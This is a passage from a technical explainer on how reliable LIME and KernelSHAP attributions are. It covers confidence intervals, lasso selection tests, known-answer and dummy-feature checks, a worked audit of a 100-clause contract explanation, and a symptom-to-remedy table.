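The weighted residuals and the squared coefficients determine σ², and a 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting distribution for a coefficient. Slack and colleagues computed such intervals from 100 masks and checked whether they contained the coefficients fitted to 10,000 masks. They did 91.4% to 97.2% of the time with LIME's weights and 87.9% to 98.4% of the time with the Shapley kernel.

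They also derived the number of masks needed for a 95% interval of ±h. With uniform masks and equal weights, it is m ≈ 4σ²·(1.96/h)², where σ is the standard deviation of the remainder. For example, σ = 0.3 and h = 0.1 give about 138 masks.

These intervals fail when masks are scarce. In the example with 100 features, 32 masks and a true coefficient of 10, the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 4.9. It falls far below 10 because the prior, which favors small coefficients, determines whatever the masks didn't measure. The image tests didn't reveal this problem because they had only 20 superpixels, which gave them five masks per feature.

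### What carries over to the lasso

A lasso coefficient can be exactly zero in most runs, so its error isn't normally distributed. If the threshold is 0.5 and a feature's true coefficient is 0.3, the estimate is zero in nearly every batch. The estimated standard deviation is then close to zero, even though the error is 0.3. Bayesian intervals computed only for features that have already been selected, as Slack and colleagues suggest for sparse explanations, don't account for the uncertainty of the selection.

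Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME tests the selection itself. At each step, the lasso path admits the feature whose column has the largest average product with the current residual. S-LIME compares the two leading candidates, with averages ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ (signs flipped where needed to make them positive), and accepts the leader only if

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > z_α·√(2s²/m).

Here s² is the variance, across masks, of the difference between the two products, and z_α is 1.645 for a 5% test. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the test checks whether a second, equally noisy sample would give the same order. If the test fails with p-value p, S-LIME raises the number of masks from m to m·(z_α/z_p)² and starts again. With 1,000 masks and p = 0.2, the new number is about 3,800. Two equally important features would never pass, so the user has to set a maximum.

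The test is approximate and assumes more masks than features. It compares only the top two candidates, and each restart gives a wrong order another chance to pass. It also concerns only the order of selection. Zhou and colleagues tried it on the function

10·sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.05)² + 5.2x₄ + 5x₅

and got perfect agreement between runs. They expected x₁ to come before x₂, but at the point they explained the slopes are 10.9 for x₁ and 11.3 for x₂. The published scores measure agreement and don't reveal which order the runs agreed on.

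A randomized lasso gives selection frequencies without further model evaluations. Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, add normal noise to the fitting problem, refit many times and count how often each feature is selected. Their method fits training data rather than masks, but the theory includes an ordinary lasso with equal weights as a special case. In a gene-expression example with 17,322 features, the median fit selected 94 genes, and typically only 15 of those were selected in more than 90% of refits.

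They proved that changing one response by an amount δ changes any selection probability by at most a constant times |δ|, divided by the standard deviation of the noise added to each response. More observations don't tighten the bound if that noise stays the same size. The refits also use the same masks, so they can't reveal anything those masks didn't measure. In the earlier case of three features and two masks, with true coefficients (3, 0, 3), a lightly randomized lasso would select feature 2 almost every time, even though its true coefficient is 0.

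| Method | Least squares, m well above d | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Covert and Lee's batches | Valid | Show variation between runs, but not shrinkage or features that every batch drops |
| Slack and colleagues' intervals | Approximately valid | Not valid, and too narrow after selection |
| S-LIME's test | Not applicable | Approximately valid for the order of selection if m exceeds d |
| Randomized lasso | Not applicable | Valid for selection frequencies on the sampled masks |

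### Tests with known answers

A test with a known answer is more informative than agreement with another attribution method, which is weak evidence because the two methods may estimate different quantities. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

The simplest check replaces the model with a known formula, such as five planted effects and a few products, and runs the rest of the pipeline unchanged. This catches coding errors such as counting the Shapley kernel twice. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) uses a more realistic version, in which a decision tree divides data with eight features into regions, each with its own known linear coefficients.

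Exact Shapley values can be computed for tree models, so an estimate can be checked against them on real data. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact methods for several other classes, including linear models, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks. But the exact values must use the same value function as the estimate. Mayer and Wüthrich warn that the standard tree algorithm fills in removed features conditionally on the kept ones, while KernelSHAP usually does not. If two columns are identical and the model uses only the first, KernelSHAP gives the first column all the credit, while a conditional reference gives each column half, so a correct fit would appear to fail.

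*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes lower and upper bounds on exact Shapley values for small neural networks. The algorithm fixes some features as kept or removed, then bounds the effect of the feature being scored over the group of masks that match those choices. If it has fixed s features and kept r of them, the group carries a share 1/[(s + 1)·C(s, r)] of the Shapley weight. Summing the weighted bounds over all groups gives bounds on the Shapley value, and splitting the groups further narrows the gap between them, to zero if necessary. The running time can still grow exponentially with the number of features d.

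One can test an attribution on the actual model by planting a feature in the input, such as a sentence with an invented fact, then asking about that fact and seeing whether the sentence ranks first. This works only if the model uses the planted feature. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example where the features that carry the signal differ from the features the model uses. One sensor records a signal plus noise, another records only the noise, and the best model subtracts the second from the first. Their benchmark would count credit for the second sensor as an error, although the model depends on it.

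Dummy features measure the noise in a fit directly. They are extra bits, say 20, added to every mask and included in the regression. They are drawn like the other bits but don't affect the model's input, so their coefficients show how large the attribution of a feature with no effect can get by chance. A real feature with no effect exceeds all 20 dummies with probability 1/21, so about four or five out of 95 such features will do so. Knockoffs, described earlier, turn the same idea into a rule for selecting features. Dummies don't reveal when the regression attributes one real feature's effect to another because their mask entries are correlated, and in least squares each dummy uses up a degree of freedom.

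### An audit with numbers

A user explains an answer about a contract with 100 clauses, using 200 uniform masks and least squares on the log-odds. Unknown to the user, five clauses each raise the log-odds by 1.4, the other 95 each raise or lower it by 0.15, and the remainder, which these effects don't explain, has a variance of 1. The total variance of the log-odds is then about 4. The figures below are expected values, and real measurements would vary around them.

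The centered design has full rank and a condition number of 5.8. All weights are equal, so the effective number of evaluations is 200. These diagnostics reveal no problem, but two masks per feature is a small sample.

The user draws another 200 masks for a second run and also uses them as held-out masks for the first. The first run's R² on these masks is 0.50. The two top-10 lists share only five clauses, an overlap of 5/15 = 0.33. These five lead both lists, with estimates mostly between 1.0 and 1.8. The other five in each list have estimates mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. A clause's two estimates typically differ by 0.28, which implies a standard error of 0.28/√2 = 0.20 per run.

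Fitting to all 400 masks lowers the standard error to 0.12 and raises R² on 100 new masks to 0.67. The remainder can be estimated from the scores at 200 and 400 masks. For least squares, the held-out squared error is about σ²·[1 + d/(m − d − 1)]. This error was 2.0 at 200 masks and 1.33 at 400, and both values give σ² ≈ 1. Any additive fit can therefore reach an R² of at most 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, and a fit to 1,000 masks would reach only 0.72.

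A user who only needs to name the clauses that drive the answer can accept the top five, each about 12 standard errors from zero, but should leave out those ranked six to ten. An effect of 0.15 is barely larger than its standard error, and reducing that error to a third of the effect would take about 1,700 masks. If the minor clauses matter collectively, grouping them by section makes more sense than using that many masks, although opposite effects within a section would cancel.

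Predicting the output after deleting several clauses requires a surrogate with interactions, because even the best additive fit leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. Before relying on this surrogate, the user should confirm that it explains more than 75% of the variance on held-out masks.

### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank below d (d − 1 with the sum constraint) | Too few or repeated masks, or features that always switch together | Draw more masks, merge the features, or use the lasso if few features matter |
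| Full rank but a large condition number | Budget close to d, or correlated masks | Use several masks per feature; use ridge if that is impossible |
| Effective number far below m | Kernel too narrow, or uneven sampling corrections | Build the weights into the sampling, and check the rank again |
| Held-out R² keeps rising with the budget | Sampling error, often with many small effects | Raise the budget or group features |
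| Held-out R² levels off well below 1 | Interactions | Accept the coefficients as averages, or change the surrogate |
| Good predictions on random masks, poor ones near the full input | Masks too far from the input | Raise the inclusion probability, or test single deletions |
| Runs agree on the leaders but not on the rest | Small effects of similar size | Report a shorter list or group features |
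| Runs agree, but doubling the budget changes the sizes | Shrinkage | Add masks, and refit selected features without a penalty |
| Dummy features rank among the leaders | Noise as large as the effects | Raise the budget or reduce the number of features |
| Exactly ten nonzero SHAP values | The package's default cap | Set `l1_reg` to 0 |
| Known-answer test fails at a large budget | Coding error, or a different value function | Check the weights, the sum constraint and the replacement rule |
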